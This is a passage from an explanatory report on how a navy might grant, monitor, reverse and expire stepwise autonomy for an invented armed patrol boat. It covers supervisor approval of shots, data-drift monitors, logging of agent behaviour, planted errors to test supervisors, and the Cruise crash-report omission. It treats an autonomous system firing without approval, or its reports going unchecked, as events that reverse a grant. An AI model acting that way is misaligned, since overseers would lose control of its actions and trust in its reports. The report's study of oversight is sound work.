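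The rule compares two arrangements but doesn't show that either is acceptable. If waiting near civilian traffic caused 10 units of harm, the boat's expected harm would be lower acting alone (10 units) than under supervision (11 units). But 10 units is 100 times the expected harm of acting alone in open water, and the navy might reject both arrangements and send a crewed boat instead. The navy therefore needs to set a maximum acceptable harm as well as compare the arrangements.

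Officials can't trade legal duties against the harm from waiting. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to take feasible precautions to check their targets. If lawyers conclude that the boat can't meet these duties when it fires alone near ferries, a higher W doesn't make such firing lawful. Officials should remove unlawful options before applying the rule.

### A stepwise grant for the patrol boat

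The navy could combine the claims and trial numbers from earlier sections into the following invented grant. Each permission applies only in waves of up to 1 metre and visibility of at least 1 kilometre:

| Step | What the boat may do | Evidence needed | Events that reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol by day with a supervisor on the loop | 368 encounters without a close pass; 36 staged errors, all caught by the supervisor; 2,995 successful stop orders; 299 successful responses to a lost radio link | Two close passes in a block of 1,000 encounters, or one ignored stop order |
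| 2 | Patrol at night under the same supervision | The same encounters and staged errors, repeated at night | The same events, or a camera fault that affects night vision |
| 3 | Warn vessels by day with a supervisor on the loop | Warnings to 29 out of 29 staged attackers; no more than 3 false warnings to 773 harmless vessels | A rise in false warnings above 1%, or a disguise that regularly defeats the software |
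| 4 | Patrol for up to an hour without a supervisor, away from ferry lanes | 2,995 encounters by day and 2,995 at night, with no close passes or human interventions; successful trials of unanswered calls for help | Two close passes in a block of 1,000 encounters, or a call for help that leaves the boat somewhere dangerous |
| 5 | Fire after the supervisor approves the shot | Trials of identification, aim and what lies behind the target; about 4,600 staged false alarms, all refused; a check of the gun lock; a full legal review | Any shot without approval, or approval of a harmless target in an exercise |
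| 6 | Fire without approval | None yet; the navy withholds this permission, and under the American directive it would probably also need both senior reviews | Not applicable |

The navy doesn't have to grant these permissions in order. Daytime warnings, for instance, don't depend on night patrols. The earlier identification trial already provides some of the evidence for step 3. Its daytime false alarms were just rare enough to support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, but the navy still needs more staged attackers.

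The events that reverse a step need as much thought as the evidence for granting it. A boat with a true rate of 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters will have one about every 200 days, so suspending the grant each time would often penalise bad luck. Under the two-in-1,000 rule, this boat would lose its grant by chance about once in 12 years. If its rate rose to 1 in 200, it would trigger the rule in 96% of 20-day blocks. A boat exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would trigger the rule in 26% of blocks, so the navy may suspend some boats that only just meet its standard.

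Some events, such as a navigation fault that unlocks the gun, should reverse a grant of autonomy the first time they happen. The supervisor should be able to suspend a permission immediately, but only the official who granted it should restore it, and only after seeing new evidence.

A reversal should also return the boat to a permission that good evidence still supports, which may not be the previous step. If salt damages the camera, the navy might have to suspend steps 1 to 4 together and control the boat remotely.

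### Watching the system in service

Once a system is fielded, the Department of Defense recommends monitoring it through data logs and user reports, running regular trials in difficult conditions, and continuing adversarial tests. This takes staff and money, and it can interrupt operations.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 also requires the programme manager to set criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational tests. The test strategy must include a plan for detecting changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. Testers must support measures such as automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. But an earlier version may not be safe if the sensors or other equipment have changed since it was tested.

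The manual also requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which is a change in the inputs a system receives. In the invented harbour, the share of vessels with plastic hulls might rise from 5% in winter to 25% in summer. A monitor that counts hull types could alert the navy to the change before an accident happens.

Monitors need to record an agentic AI system's actions as well as check its inputs. A planning agent might start using a different tool, or rely on something in its memory, while its inputs look the same as before. Richard and colleagues found that current monitoring is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour.

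Incident records should include near misses and human interventions, not just accidents. Even then they will have gaps, because the boat can't log an attacker it never detected. The navy could find some of these missed attackers by comparing the boat's log with recordings from the harbour's radar.

Approval records can also be misleading. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when people approve its recommendations out of habit. They recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. The navy could also occasionally plant errors to check whether the supervisor is catching a smaller share of them.

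The records need protection. Porter and colleagues warn that an enemy who reads them could partly work out how a system behaves, and that one who alters them could corrupt later training and tests.

### Expiry dates and retesting

A grant of autonomy normally continues until somebody withdraws it. For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They describe fielding such a system as a continuing decision.

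The invented boat's navigation evidence could expire after a year, or sooner if the navy moves the boat, replaces a sensor or changes the software. If the named officer doesn't renew the grant with fresh evidence, the boat goes back to a more closely supervised step. An expiry date makes somebody look at the evidence again, although it is a crude limit because the boat doesn't suddenly become unsafe when the year ends. Closer supervision is also better than switching the boat off, which could leave the harbour undefended because of a late renewal.

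Directive 3000.09 also requires tests when a weapon changes. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) quotes the procedure from the version then in force. After the initial operational test, any further change had to go through verification and testing to check that it hadn't degraded critical safety features. Testers had to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work, and automate them where feasible. They also had to identify new operating states and changes in the transitions between states. Each new or revised state needed its own tests, and changes in those transitions could require another operational test of the whole system.

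Suppose the invented boat has five operating states, or modes: patrolling, warning, stopped, anchored and under remote control. It could in principle move from any of these to any of the other four, making 20 possible changes. If an update adds a sixth state, following a suspicious vessel, the number rises to 30. Engineers must block each of the ten new changes or show that it is safe. For example, the boat must not go straight from following a vessel to anchoring in a ferry lane.

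Counting states misses some important changes. After retraining, the boat might have the same six states but recognise fewer kayaks while patrolling, so the regression tests need to cover performance within each state too. Tate and Sparrow acknowledge that nobody yet knows in general how much retesting is enough.

Systems that keep learning in service make retesting harder still. Porter and colleagues advise the Department of Defense not to pursue them for now, because each change may improve performance, worsen it or make no difference. They recommend saving data from new experiences, checking it, retraining the system periodically and testing each update before the whole fleet receives it. If a programme uses continuous learning anyway, they suggest frequent basic checks by the unit, less frequent checks by an expert, and formal tests of major upgrades.

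Tate and colleagues are more open to learning systems, but they would require periodic relicensing. They suggest that a monitor could trigger a recall if a system's decisions departed from the expected behaviour. If the new licence were narrower than the old one, engineers might be able to reset the system to the version they first fielded.

### Public records of real approvals

Public evidence about staged military approvals is limited. The main American proposals rely on hypothetical cases, such as the reconnaissance aircraft and the autonomous fighter. The Department of Defense describes task-based certification without naming a system that has been through it. The services may have approved systems in steps through unpublished safety releases or orders to units.

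Staged testing is better documented. Between 2022 and 2026, officials allowed the AI pilots on the X-62A to do more at each stage, with a safety pilot aboard. These permissions covered only testing, so they don't show how officials would decide to widen or withdraw autonomy in a combat unit.

Information on the directive's senior reviews is also incomplete. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The outlet described more recent Pentagon statements as more ambiguous. The yearly reports that Congress now requires may not become public.

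A civilian case shows how an authority can withdraw permission after an accident. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi on 2 October 2023. The taxi braked but ran her over. Its software didn't detect her underneath, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then left the dragging out of its crash report. As a result of these events, the company's operating permit was suspended, its chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, eventually shut it down.

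Even a fallback that is normally safe, such as pulling over after a crash, needs tests in the situations that will trigger it. The incomplete report also shows that if the navy relied on its contractor to report the boat's failures, it might not learn of an event that should reverse the grant of autonomy. The navy could reduce this risk by having the boat send its logs directly to the independent testers.
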